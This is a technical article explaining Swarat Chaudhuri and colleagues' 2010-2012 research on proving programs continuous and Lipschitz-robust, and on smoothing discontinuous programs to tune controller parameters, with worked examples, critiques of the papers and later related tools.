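# Swarat Chaudhuri's early program analysis: continuity, robustness and smooth interpretation of programs

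## What it means for a program to be continuous or robust

Between 2010 and 2012, the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri and four co-authors applied ideas from calculus to ordinary computer programs. Calculus deals largely with continuous functions, where a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Levers and electrical circuits mostly behave this way within their working range. Computer scientists had long believed that software does not, and some thought this was one reason it fails so often.

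David Parnas made that case in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan known as "Star Wars". Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises". An engineer can analyse such a system mathematically, test that its parts stay within their normal range, and trust the result. Software has far too many states to test exhaustively, it lacks the repetitive structure that makes computer hardware manageable, and the functions it computes are not continuous. Parnas thought that no improvement in technology would remove this difference. He saw logic as the obvious substitute for calculus because it can deal with discontinuous functions, but he doubted that it had yet been shown to work on real software.

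Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, argued that this view is too sweeping, since many everyday programs are continuous and a largely automatic method can prove it. Their article draws together two research papers. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) deals with whether a program is continuous at all. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011), written with Sara Navidpour as well, quantifies how strongly the output can respond to changes in the input. Chaudhuri's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists three more papers from the same years, all with Armando Solar-Lezama, on the related idea of replacing a program full of jumps with a smooth approximation that numerical search can work on. One of them is *Smooth interpretation* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2010).

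Dick Hamlet of Portland State University had already argued in 2002, in *Continuity in Software Systems*, that testing is useful only when the system being tested is continuous. An engineer who tests a lever under a few loads can infer how it behaves under the loads in between only because its response doesn't change abruptly. Hamlet wanted to be able to make the same inference about software, and he traced the difficulty to conditional statements, where a program chooses between two courses of action. Chaudhuri and colleagues report in the 2012 article that he concluded "it is not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity" once a program contains loops. *Proving Programs Continuous* (2012), the commentary that accompanied their article, also identifies loops as the obstacle that had stopped automatic reasoning.

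### States, paths and distances

A program's *state* is the values its variables hold at a given moment, and running the program turns an initial state into a final one. A *branch* is a statement of the form "if B then do this, else do that". B is the branch's *guard*, and the guard's *boundary* is the set of states where a tiny change can flip B between true and false. A *control-flow path* is the sequence of statements that the program executes on some input. The program can follow different paths on two nearly identical inputs if they lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

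Chaudhuri and his co-authors studied a small programming language with assignments, branches and loops, whose only arithmetic operations are addition and multiplication. Along any one path, a program in this language computes a polynomial in its real-valued inputs, and polynomials are continuous. Discontinuities can therefore occur only where a change in input switches the program from one path to another, as Hamlet had already noted.

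Defining a small change requires a distance between values. The distance between two numbers is their ordinary difference, |x − y|. The distance between two arrays (numbered lists of values) of the same length is the largest difference between items in the same position, so an array is at distance 0.1 from the original whether one item or every item has moved by 0.1. Arrays of different lengths are infinitely far apart. A graph, meaning a set of points with weighted links between them, is treated as the array of its link weights. An ε-change to a road map therefore alters each road's length by at most ε and doesn't add or remove any roads.

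The language is simplified in two ways: every program must terminate on every input, and real numbers have infinite precision. Physical computers round real numbers, so the theory does not cover rounding errors. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept this limitation in the 2011 paper because they can still rule out faults in a program's logic, and because programmers arguably think in exact real numbers when they design numerical algorithms.

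The aim was to prove that programs have these properties. An analysis is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It may still fail to prove some true properties, and for a language as expressive as this one, some such failures are unavoidable. *Abstract interpretation* is a common way to build a sound analysis. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. For example, if x is between 0 and 10, then after "x := x + 1" it is between 1 and 11 in every execution. An *SMT solver* is an automatic theorem prover for formulas about things like numbers and arrays. Chaudhuri's group used one called Z3 to settle the logical questions that their proof rules generate.

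### Two definitions

The definition of a continuous program adapts the ε-δ definition from calculus textbooks. Since a program usually has several variables, the definition fixes one input variable, x, and one output variable, y. Program P is continuous at a state σ, with respect to x and y, if:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever a state σ′ differs from σ only in x, and there by less than δ, the final values of y after running P from σ and from σ′ differ by less than ε.

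For any output tolerance ε, however strict, there must be an input margin δ that keeps the output within that tolerance. The definition puts no condition on variables other than y, so the others may change by any amount.

Continuity is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how small δ has to be. A program that computes x² is continuous everywhere, but adding 0.01 to its input changes the output by about 0.02 when x is 1, by about 20 when x is 1,000, and by about 20,000 when x is a million. For eˣ, the same change moves the output by about 0.01 at x = 0 and by nearly five million at x = 20. For any fixed output tolerance, both programs have a suitable δ at every input, but it shrinks as x grows and can become smaller than a sensor's fixed margin of error.

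Lipschitz continuity deals with this by limiting how much the output can change relative to the input. Program P has *Lipschitz constant* K, with respect to x and y, if changing x by any amount ε, however large, changes the final value of y by at most K·ε from every initial state. The 2011 paper calls such a program K-*robust*. K may depend on the size of the input, which is 1 for a single number and N for an array of N items, but not on the values the input holds. So an array program can have constant N, but x² and eˣ have no Lipschitz constant over the real numbers, because any fixed K is too small once x is large enough. Any program with a Lipschitz constant is continuous, but the converse is false, since x² and eˣ are both continuous.

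Both definitions can be restricted to a region of the input space. Between −10 and 10, x² does have a Lipschitz constant, namely 20. Chaudhuri and colleagues build this option into the 2011 definition because many realistic programs are robust only in parts of their range. (The guarantee that researchers usually seek for neural networks is more local still, and covers only the inputs near one given input.)

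The difference between continuity and the Lipschitz condition matters for the argument with Parnas, who wrote that in a continuous system small changes in inputs cause "correspondingly small" changes in outputs. Strictly speaking, this requires the Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in output to a constant multiple of the change in input. Hamlet, discussing safety margins, said that continuity was not enough and that something like a Lipschitz condition was needed.

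### Familiar algorithms under the definitions

Even if branches are the only source of jumps, a program with branches can still be continuous. Sorting is the standard example. Every classic sorting algorithm compares items and branches on the result, and a tiny change to an item can move it to a different place in the output. Yet sorting has Lipschitz constant 1. For example, the array 5.0, 4.9, 8.0 sorts to 4.9, 5.0, 8.0. If the first item drops by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1, the two swap ranks and the program takes a different path, but the sorted array is unchanged.

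In general, let s be the k-th smallest item, so that at least k items are no larger than s. If no item moves by more than ε, those k items are still no larger than s + ε, so the new k-th smallest cannot exceed s + ε. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that it cannot fall below s − ε. The output contains only the value in each position, so it does not matter which original item that value came from.

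Given a graph and a starting point, a shortest-path program can return both the distance to each destination and the route that achieves it. The distances have Lipschitz constant N, where N is the number of links in the graph. A shortest route uses each link at most once, so if every link changes by at most ε, the length of any candidate route changes by at most N·ε, and so does the minimum over all of them. The route, however, can change abruptly. Suppose a town lies 10 km away by the coast road and 10.01 km away over the hills. If the coast road becomes 20 metres longer, the reported distance rises by only 10 metres, but the recommended route switches from the coast to the hills. Chaudhuri and colleagues set the distance between two different routes at infinity, so the route has no Lipschitz constant. It would have none even if that distance were only 1, because an arbitrarily small change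 ε can switch the route, and 1 exceeds K·ε for every K once ε is small enough.

Whether a shortest-path program is robust therefore depends on which output matters to the user. The same is true of programs that compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a graph. The tree's total weight is robust with constant N, but the tree itself can change abruptly when two candidates are nearly tied.

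The constant also depends on how we measure distance between inputs. The constant for the tree's cost is N because we measure a change to the graph by its largest change to any link, which allows all N links to move by ε at once. If we instead add up the changes to all the links, a total change of ε can alter the cost of any tree by at most ε, and the constant drops from N to 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote to the 2011 paper, where the sum removes the factor N from their bound for a class of loops. Which measure is better depends on where the errors come from. If every road on the map was surveyed with the same instrument, each link has its own error and the largest change is the natural choice.

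Whether a program that solves the knapsack problem is continuous depends on which input changes. The program takes N items, each with a cost and a value, and returns the greatest total value that a fixed budget can buy. The answer is Lipschitz continuous in the items' values, with constant N, because at most N chosen items can each gain or lose ε. It is discontinuous in the costs. If the only item costs 10 and is worth 500, and the budget is 10, then raising the cost to 10.001 changes the answer from 500 to 0. Lowering the budget to 9.999 has the same effect.

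Every correct knapsack solver must have this jump, because the jump is part of the problem itself. Robustness and correctness are separate properties. For example, a program that always returns zero is useless, but it is perfectly robust because its Lipschitz constant is 0.

Parnas's general statement that the functions software computes are not continuous is false for sorting and shortest-path distances. But he was writing about whole systems, particularly an enormous battle-management system, and Chaudhuri and colleagues concede in the 2012 article that complete software systems are rarely continuous. They offer a way to find the modules that are. Hamlet went further and held that software's real strength lies in discontinuous tasks that no other technology can handle, such as compiling programs or playing chess.

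Under the ε-δ definition, every program with an integer input is trivially continuous in that input, because δ can be chosen smaller than 1 and no two different integers are that close. Even a program that returns a million for positive integers and zero for the rest counts as continuous. Hamlet discussed a definition for integers, due to Rosenfeld, that avoids this by requiring both ε and δ to be at least 1, so that a step to the neighbouring integer always counts. But this definition is too strict, since it makes the function that returns x continuous and the function that returns x + x continuous nowhere, because each step of 1 in the input moves the output by 2.

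The Lipschitz constant is a more sensible measure for integer programs, being 1 for x and 2 for x + x, so it is the property worth proving for them. The easy way to prove it is to treat the integers as real numbers. If sorting has constant 1 on real numbers, then it has constant 1 on integers, because every integer is a real number. But this method fails for the program "if x > 0 then x := x + 1", which leaves x unchanged otherwise. On integers its constant is 2, because moving the input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 2, and no other pair of inputs gives a larger ratio of output change to input change. On real numbers, an input of 0 gives 0 and an input of 0.001 gives 1.001, so the program is discontinuous and has no Lipschitz constant. A proof over the real numbers will therefore miss the constant that the program has on integers.

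## How continuity and bounded response are proved from program text

Proving continuity directly from the ε-δ definition requires comparing each run of a program with every nearby run, including runs that take a different path. In the 2010 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced that comparison with logical conditions that don't involve small changes, so an ordinary SMT solver can check them. Their method builds a proof up from the smallest pieces of the program. Assignments are always continuous. Two continuous pieces run in sequence are also continuous if the second is continuous at every state the first can produce, but branches and loops take more work to prove continuous.

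### Branches and loops

A branch is continuous if both of its alternatives are continuous and they give the same result everywhere on the guard's boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate this rule in the 2012 article with a one-line program:

if x > 2 then x := x/2 else x := −5x + 11

The guard can change value only at x = 2, where the first alternative gives 1 and the second gives −10 + 11, which is also 1. Inputs just above and just below 2 take different paths but produce outputs that are close together, so the program is continuous. If the 11 were a 12, the alternatives would give 1 and 2 at x = 2, so the program would be discontinuous and the proof would fail.

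The tool finds the boundary by turning the comparison into an equation, so "x > 2" becomes "x = 2". The equation can also hold at states where the guard's value doesn't change. For example, "if x² < 0 then y := 1 else y := 0" always sets y to 0, but the rule compares the two branches at x² = 0, where they give 1 and 0, so the proof fails. The analysis is still sound, since it has only failed to prove something true.

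The rule for loops requires one pass through the body to be continuous, so that a small difference between two runs stays small after each pass. The two runs may still stop after different numbers of passes, so the rule also requires *synchronized termination*: on the boundary of the loop's guard, one more pass must leave the relevant variables unchanged. In the loop "while x > 0 do x := x − 1", each pass is continuous, but a run that starts at 1 ends at 0, while a run that starts at 1.001 needs an extra pass and ends at −0.999. The loop fails the synchronized termination condition because a pass at x = 0 takes x to −1.

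Bubble Sort meets the condition. It repeatedly goes through the array, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Whole-number counters control its two nested loops, so a small change to the items cannot change the number of passes. The innermost step is "if A[i] > A[i+1], swap them". At the boundary of this test the two items are equal, so swapping them changes nothing. The branch rule therefore proves that this step is continuous, and the loop rule extends the result to the inner loop and then to the outer one.

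Swapping two items requires a temporary variable, and the two alternatives leave different values in it. This is harmless because the program always overwrites that variable before reading it. The loop rule checks for this by requiring that the variables in the proof not depend on the starting values of variables outside it. The proof does not establish that Bubble Sort sorts.

The loop rule fails on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance for every place on a map. On each pass it picks the unfinished place with the smallest provisional distance, marks it as finished, and checks whether going through it shortens the way to its neighbours. Suppose A and B are tied at 3 km, A has a 2 km road to C, and B has a 4 km road to D. If the algorithm picks A, after that pass it has a distance of 5 km for C and none for D. If B is slightly closer, the algorithm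 picks B instead and has a distance of 7 km for D and none for C. A single pass is therefore discontinuous, even though the final distances are continuous.

Chaudhuri's group handled this with a stronger rule called *epoch induction*, which treats a run of tied passes as one step. After processing A and B in either order, the algorithm has 5 km for C and 7 km for D. A tiny change to the map can reorder the passes within the run, but later passes still come after it. The run as a whole is continuous, so the proof can proceed from one run to the next.

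Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the tool proved 11 of 13 algorithms continuous. These included three shortest-path algorithms (Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Floyd-Warshall), two for minimum spanning trees (Prim and Kruskal), and Bubble, Merge and Selection Sort. Quick Sort was among the failures, although it computes the same function as the other sorts. The analysis works on the program's text, so its success depends on how the algorithm is written. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the 13 because they were known to be continuous, so the result is little evidence of how the tool would perform on ordinary software.

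Programmers also had to do some of the work by hand. They sometimes had to mark the groups for epoch induction, and they had to supply any complicated loop invariant (a fact that holds at the start of every pass). Existing heuristics could have automated some of this, but the tool did not use them.

### From continuity to a Lipschitz constant

The 2011 paper builds on this result. Its central theorem is that a program has Lipschitz constant K exactly when it is continuous and each control-flow path, taken alone, has constant K. Suppose both conditions hold and an input moves steadily from one value to another. While the program stays on one path, the output changes at most K times as fast as the input. When the program switches paths, continuity rules out a jump. The total change in output is therefore at most K times the distance the input moves.

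This argument requires every input between the two being compared to belong to the region under study. Chaudhuri and colleagues' 2011 paper states the theorem for any set of inputs, and in that form it is false. A counterexample is the program "if x > 0 then y := 10 else y := 0", with x restricted to x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. The program is continuous on that set because inputs on opposite sides of zero are at least 2 apart. On each path y does not vary with x, so the theorem gives a constant of 0, but moving x from −1 to 1 changes y from 0 to 10.

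The theorem can be repaired by requiring the set of inputs to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Intervals are convex, so the theorem still holds for the most obvious restrictions, such as a sensor's operating range. The 2012 version avoids the problem by dealing only with unrestricted inputs.

To bound the slope of every path, the analysis computes a robustness matrix for each piece of the program. The matrix has a row for each variable's final value and a column for each variable's initial value, and each entry bounds how steeply the one depends on the other. For two statements in sequence, the analysis multiplies their matrices, which amounts to the chain rule from calculus. Take "y := 3x" followed by "x := x + 2y". Listing x before y, and separating rows with a semicolon, the calculation is:

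(1 2; 0 1) · (1 0; 3 0) = (7 0; 3 0)

The 7 is correct, since the final x is x + 2·3x = 7x.

At a branch, the analysis merges the two paths' matrices by taking the larger entry in each position. The program from the start of this section has slope ½ on one path and −5 on the other. The matrices hold absolute values, so the merged entry is 5. Since the program is continuous, 5 is its Lipschitz constant.

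A Lipschitz bound can be meaningless without the continuity proof. One of the 2011 examples is "if x ≤ y then z := −2x + y else z := 3y + x". Merging the branches gives bounds of 2 for x and 3 for y. But at x = y = 1 the branches give −1 and 4, so the output jumps there and the program has no Lipschitz constant.

Using absolute values also loses information. The program "y := −x; x := x + y" always ends with x at 0, but the matrices bound the slope by 1 + 1 = 2 because they cannot represent the cancellation. They still do better than the standard technique of describing a program's values by linear inequalities. For a program that sets z to the absolute value of x + y, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the best such description was "z is at least x + y and at least −x − y", which puts no limit on how steeply z can rise.

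### Loops and growing bounds

If a loop runs at most M times, the analysis raises the matrix of its body to the power M. Since the loop may stop early, the bound must not shrink from one pass to the next. Both papers require every entry to be either 0 or at least 1 for this reason, but that does not fully guarantee it. Suppose the body is "x := y; y := 0" and the loop may run once or twice. The squared matrix has only zeros for these variables, but after a single pass x equals the old y, with slope 1. Also requiring every diagonal entry to be at least 1 fixes this, and the existing rules already allow the analysis to raise entries this way.

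A more practical problem is that powers grow fast. One pass of Dijkstra's algorithm can update several distances, so its matrix may have an entry of 2 or more, and N passes then give a bound of around 2^N. The true constant is N. The 2011 paper therefore adds a rule for loops that use each item of the input at most once. Suppose that each pass changes the output according to

output := c₁ · output + c₂ · item + c₃

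where c₁ is between −1 and 1 and c₂ is between −k and k. An item enters the calculation once, with slope at most k, and later passes cannot amplify its effect. If all N items move by ε, the output moves by at most k·N·ε. Dijkstra's algorithm qualifies because it never returns to a place it has finished, and Kruskal's qualifies because it discards each link after examining it. Sorting needs even less. A sorting program copies items without doing arithmetic on them, so every path has slope 1.

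According to the 2012 article, the tool used these methods to find the best possible constant for 9 of the 11 algorithms it had proved continuous. For Floyd-Warshall, the best bound it could find was exponential in N³. That bound is useless in practice, because 2 to the power N³ is already more than 130 million when N is 3.

The two papers give different constants for Bellman-Ford. In 2011 Chaudhuri and colleagues list it among the programs proved to have constant N by the use-once rule. In 2012 Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the tool could only certify N². Both bounds are true, since the actual constant is N, but only N² follows from the rules as described. Bellman-Ford goes through the whole list of links about N times, so it reads each link repeatedly and the use-once rule doesn't apply to the program as a whole. Each update can add one link's length to a distance, so roughly N²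 updates give a bound of N².

### Real code

The 2011 experiments included nine textbook algorithms, each of which took at most 1.5 seconds and three queries to the SMT solver. The researchers had to rewrite some programs by hand to fit the form the loop rule requires. For a recursive knapsack solver, they also had to state how each call divides the array.

The tenth example came from a car's transmission controller. It is nine lines long but has a chain of branches on throttle angle and speed, and the analysis involved 60 proof obligations and took 8.77 seconds. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that one of its two output pressures has constant 1 and that the other is discontinuous.

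The second verdict doesn't match the printed code, which always selects gear 3 or gear 4 and then sets the second pressure to 1,000 if the gear is at least 3. That condition always holds, so the second pressure is constant, like the first. The printed code may differ from the code that was analysed, or the tool may have raised a false alarm. If the tool treats gears as real numbers, gear 3 lies exactly on the boundary of "gear ≥ 3", and the branch rule would fail there.

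Majumdar and Saha (2009), in *Symbolic Robustness Analysis*, had already studied the robustness of this controller code with a different method, symbolic execution, which runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions that lead to each path. Their tool then searches for the largest difference in output that a given disturbance to the input can cause, and generates test inputs that cause it. This is more useful to an engineer whose controller's output is meant to jump, because a jump of 2 units may be acceptable and a jump of 2,000 may not. But the result applies to one chosen size of disturbance, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers every size.

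*Continuity Analysis of Floating Point Software* (Bushnell, 2011), from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the branch rule to find faults. Bushnell's tool takes each pair of paths, works out the boundary between them, and solves for points on it where their results differ. In one example, a program returns x + y on one path and x − y on another, and the two paths meet where x = y. The results there are 2x and 0, so the output jumps everywhere on that boundary except at the origin. Bushnell used the tool to generate tests for selected code from an air-traffic system that helps keep aircraft apart.

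### Skipping work safely

A Lipschitz constant can also justify approximations that make a program faster. *Loop perforation* speeds up a program by skipping some passes of a long loop, often with surprisingly little damage to the output. Chaudhuri and colleagues used robustness to explain when a gentler version, which reuses earlier results in the skipped passes, is safe. Suppose a program performs a slow calculation on each item in an array and combines the results. The faster version does the calculation only for the first item in each pair of neighbours and reuses the result for the second. Its output is exactly what the original program would give if the second item in each pair were a copy of the first. If neighbours differ by at most *a*, this copying changes no item by more than *a*, so for a program with Lipschitz constant *K* the error is at most *K·a*.

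Neighbouring items in images and audio are usually similar, but not always. The analysis assumes that the difference between neighbours follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let χ be the chance that a given pair differs by more than a. The chance that at least one of N pairs does so is at most N·χ, so:

probability that the error exceeds K·a ≤ N·χ

The paper gives χ as about 0.03 when a = 3σ, but if the average difference is zero, the correct value is about 0.0027. Even with that correction, N·χ exceeds 1 for arrays of more than about 370 items, and a probability bound above 1 is uninformative. Most images have far more items than that. But χ falls very quickly as a grows. At a = 5σ it is about 0.0000006, so for 1,000 items the chance of an error above 5Kσ is less than 0.1%. This error limit depends on K. If the program averages the items, K is 1 and the limit is 5σ, but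 if it adds them up, K is 1,000 and the limit is 5,000σ.

Other researchers had already found that perforation worked on several loops in Bodytrack, a program that follows a person's movements on video. The tool proved the necessary robustness for those loops, but not for another Bodytrack loop or for one in a data-clustering program, although perforation works on those too.

### Types that track sensitivity

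Lipschitz constants are also used in *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The publisher adds random noise to each answer, in proportion to the most that one person's data could change it. For example, one person can change a count of people over six feet tall by at most 1.

Reed and Pierce (2010), in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, designed a programming language for this purpose. A function's type describes what kind of data goes in and comes out, as in most languages, but it also bounds the function's Lipschitz constant, which they call its sensitivity. The type checker adds up the uses of each input, so x + x has sensitivity 2. A comparison such as "Is x greater than zero?" has no finite sensitivity, because the language treats its two possible answers as infinitely far apart.

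Programs in Reed and Pierce's type system can branch freely on data whose sensitivity doesn't matter, so Chaudhuri and colleagues slightly overstated its limits when they concluded that it would give an infinite constant to any program with a conditional branch. Reed and Pierce could even type insertion sort, by building in an operation that puts two numbers in order and declaring its sensitivity to be 1. Chaudhuri's branch rule can prove that sensitivity instead of assuming it, because swapping two equal numbers makes no difference. Reed and Pierce left open whether faster standard methods, such as merge sort and quick sort, would fit their system. Chaudhuri's tool handled merge sort but failed on quick sort.

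### Rounding errors and recent tools

Because the proofs by Chaudhuri's group ignore rounding, their guarantee can fail badly on a real computer. In exact arithmetic, for example, (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But in the usual 64-bit format, numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, and the computer rounds x + 10¹⁶ to one of them. An input of 1 gives 0 and an input of 1.001 gives 2, so changing the input by 0.001 changes the output by 2. A safety-critical controller would therefore need a separate bound on rounding error.

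Chen, Jiang and colleagues handle input error and rounding error together. They combine two copies of a program into one, model the rounding in each copy, and give the copies slightly different inputs. They then use standard verification tools to check whether the outputs can differ too much.

Work on sensitivity types also covers rounding error. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) presents NumFuzz, a language that adapts Reed and Pierce's system by measuring distance as a ratio, so that v and v·e^δ are δ apart. Squaring these numbers gives v² and v²·e^(2δ), which are 2δ apart, so x² has constant 2 under this measure, although it has none under ordinary distance. *Bean* (2025) describes a related language whose type checker bounds the backward error for each input, which is how far that input would have to change for exact arithmetic to give the computed answer.

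*Forte* (2026), a sensitivity type system for Rust, is a recent example that handles programs with loops and changing variables, the kind Chaudhuri's group studied. It supports loops that update arrays in place. In one example, which adds daily totals into seven weekday slots, a companion tool finds the loop invariant without hints, whereas in 2012 a programmer might have had to write a complicated invariant by hand. The example avoids the problem that epoch induction was designed for, because the position of each update is public, so two runs on different data write to the same slot at each step.

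*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) extends Lipschitz constants to abstract interpretation. Its rule for two programs in sequence multiplies their constants, as the 2011 analysis multiplies matrices.

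## Smooth interpretation: approximating a program by a smooth function

The analyses described so far can only prove a property that a program already has. Many useful programs are discontinuous and so have no Lipschitz constant. In 2010 Chaudhuri and Armando Solar-Lezama tried replacing such programs with smooth approximations to help choose the numerical settings of a controller.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's simplest example is a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room gets colder than one threshold and off when it gets warmer than another. The engineer knows how the temperature should vary over time, but not which thresholds will achieve this. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama combined the thermostat and a model of the room into one program. Its inputs are the two thresholds, and its output is the error, the distance between the desired and simulated temperatures. The task is to find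 the thresholds that minimize the error.

A local search starts from one setting, tries others nearby and moves towards lower errors. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama used the Nelder-Mead method, which moves a small group of trial points and needs no derivatives. But the thresholds appear only in the program's guards, so adjusting them slightly usually changes no decision and leaves the error the same. In such a flat region the search has no direction to follow and stops. When a decision does change, the error can jump. A branch inside a loop makes this worse, because the number of flat regions can grow exponentially with the number of iterations.

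### The smoothed program

Image-processing software often blurs a noisy picture before analysing it, and Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama did the same to programs. They call the function that a program P actually computes its *crisp semantics*. Its *smoothed semantics* is the average output of P after adding Gaussian noise to the input:

P_β(x) = ∫ P(y) · e^(−(y−x)²/2β²) / (β√(2π)) dy

This integral is the *convolution* of P with a Gaussian. The smoothing parameter β is the standard deviation of the noise. If P has several inputs, each gets independent noise.

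The program "if x > a then 1 else 0" jumps from 0 to 1 at a. Its average output is the probability that the noisy input exceeds a, which is Φ((x − a)/β), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Smoothing turns the step into an S-shaped curve that passes through ½ at x = a. About 95% of the rise happens between a − 1 and a + 1 when β = 0.5, and between a − 6 and a + 6 when β = 3.

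Smoothing gives a Lipschitz constant to any program whose output stays within a range of some width M. To see why, write the noisy input as x + βZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Differentiating the Gaussian inside the integral gives:

slope of P_β at x = (1/β) · average of [P(x + βZ) · Z]

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, in *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (2011), use the same derivative to prove a different bound. Since Z averages to zero, subtracting a constant from P doesn't change the slope. If that constant is the midpoint of the output range, what remains of P is never larger than M/2 in absolute value. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), so the slope is at most:

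(1/β) · (M/2) · √(2/π) = M / (β√(2π))

The smoothed step function reaches this bound at x = a. The original step function has no Lipschitz constant, but smoothing with β = 0.5 gives it one of about 0.8. Randomized smoothing, a later method for certifying neural networks, relies on the same effect. The bound doesn't help if the output is unbounded. For example, smoothing x² gives x² + β², which still has no Lipschitz constant.

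The search also needs a slope on plateaus, and smoothing creates a useful one only near a jump. At a distance of 5β from the step, the slope is about four millionths of its peak value. β must therefore be large enough for the smoothing to reach the nearest useful jump, but a larger β makes the approximation less faithful. As β shrinks to zero, the smoothed function approaches the crisp one at almost every input. Isolated points are an exception. For example, the program "if x = 0 then 1 else 0" smooths to 0 everywhere for every β, because a noisy input has no chance of being exactly 0.

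### Running a program on Gaussians

No algorithm can compute this average exactly for every program. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's 2010 algorithm approximates it by running the program once, on probability distributions. They rejected the simpler method of running the program on many random inputs near x and averaging the results, which they expected to be "hopelessly inaccurate" because the samples aren't guaranteed to cover the executions that matter.

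The state of this run is a list of Gaussian components. Each has a weight, plus a mean and a standard deviation for every variable. The run starts with one component of weight 1, centred on the input x, with standard deviation β.

At a branch, the algorithm sends a copy of each component down each path and splits the component's weight according to the probability that the guard is true. For example, if a component has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 and the guard is "x > 2", 84% of the weight goes down the true path and 16% down the false one. Both copies keep the original mean and standard deviation. An assignment changes the mean to the value of the new expression but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. This is a crude approximation, since "x := 10x" should make the standard deviation ten times larger.

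When two paths rejoin, the algorithm combines their lists. The number of components could double at every branch, so the user sets a limit. Above this limit, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two components whose means would shift least, taking their weights into account. Each pass through a loop usually leaves less weight inside it, and the algorithm stops iterating once that weight falls below 10⁻⁸. The answer is the weighted average of the final means.

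Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama illustrate the method with this program:

if x > 0 then skip else x := 0

"Skip" means do nothing, so the program returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its exact smoothed value is xΦ(x/β) + βφ(x/β), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. At x = 0.5 and β = 1, this is about 0.346 + 0.352 = 0.698. The algorithm gives the true path a weight of 0.69 and a mean of 0.5. It gives the false path a weight of 0.31, and the assignment there sets the mean to 0. It returns 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.345.

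The algorithm gets only half the right value because it leaves the shape of the Gaussian unchanged after the branch. Only positive values can take the true path, and their average is about 1.01, not 0.5. (The 2010 paper also misprints the exact formula, with β/2 in place of β/√(2π), which would give 0.787. The general formula that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama published in 2011 has the right constant.)

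With β = 1, the algorithm's answer for this program is xΦ(x) at every input. The same formula later became popular in neural networks as the GELU, an activation function (the function that each unit of a network applies to its input). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reached it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* by starting from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values in a network to zero. If a unit keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero, its average output is xΦ(x). They also describe the GELU as a smoothed version of the ReLU, an older activation function that computes exactly what the program above does. They don't cite the work on smooth interpretation, and the match is a coincidence. Both calculations multiply x by a probability without adjusting x itself.

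This approximation can create a false minimum. The GELU dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75, although the program never returns a negative number and its exact smoothed version is always positive. The dip is harmless here because the program returns its lowest value, 0, at every negative input, but in other programs a false minimum could lead the search to the wrong input.

### Searching with less and less smoothing

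The complete method starts at a random point with a large β and runs Nelder-Mead on the smoothed program. It then lowers β and searches again from the point it found, repeating this until β is very small. It restarts the whole process from new random points until time runs out, then keeps the result with the lowest error in the original program.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama tested smoothing on three controllers. For the thermostat, they report that Nelder-Mead search failed without smoothing but converged quickly with it, even though the smoothing algorithm kept only two components.

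The second controller decides when a car with five gears should change up. Its four parameters are the speeds at which the car leaves each of the first four gears, and the goal is to reach a target speed as soon as possible. Each change leaves the car out of gear for 0.8 seconds. The simulation covers 20 seconds in steps of 0.1, so the number of possible paths is very large, but the algorithm kept at most 80 components. The best speeds were 14, 24, 40 and 65. When all four parameters started at 50, or all at 40, the unsmoothed search got stuck on a plateau and the smoothed search found a good solution. When they all started at 30, the unsmoothed search did better because it started in a region that was already smooth, and smoothing had moved the minimum.

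Lowering β in steps should correct that shift, but the gearbox experiment kept β fixed during each search to study its effect. The results are therefore stronger evidence for smoothing than for the complete method.

The third controller turns a wheel to a target angle and can apply a brake. It has 11 parameters, three for the steering force and eight for deciding when to brake. The error is 0 if the wheel is within 0.00001 radians of the target at the end of the run, and 10 otherwise, so it is flat across nearly the whole parameter space. Without smoothing, the search found a useless setting that kept the brake on the whole time while the wheel drifted. With β = 0.01, it found a setting that turned the wheel steadily and braked near the end to stop it at the target angle.

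This success may owe more to the algorithm's approximations than to smoothing as defined above. Suppose the final angle is centred on the target with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of landing in such a narrow window is about 0.00004, so exact smoothing would lower the average error from 10 by only 0.0004. But the published plot for β = 0.2 shows differences of whole units. The 2010 paper gives a shortcut for guards with two conditions, multiplying their probabilities, which may explain the discrepancy. The angle has about a 50% chance of being above the window's lower edge and about a 50% chance of being below its upper edge, so the shortcut would put the chance of landing in the window at 25% and lower the error to 7.5. The paper also gives an exact formula for windows like this, and doesn't specify which method the experiment used.

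The wheel also shows a drawback of merging. A tiny change in the input can change which components the algorithm merges, making its answer jump. With at most 30 components, this brought large jumps back into the error function that smoothing was meant to remove. With 150, the large jumps had almost disappeared, but the computation was slower. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama suggested using continuity analysis to find where a program jumps and smoothing it only there.

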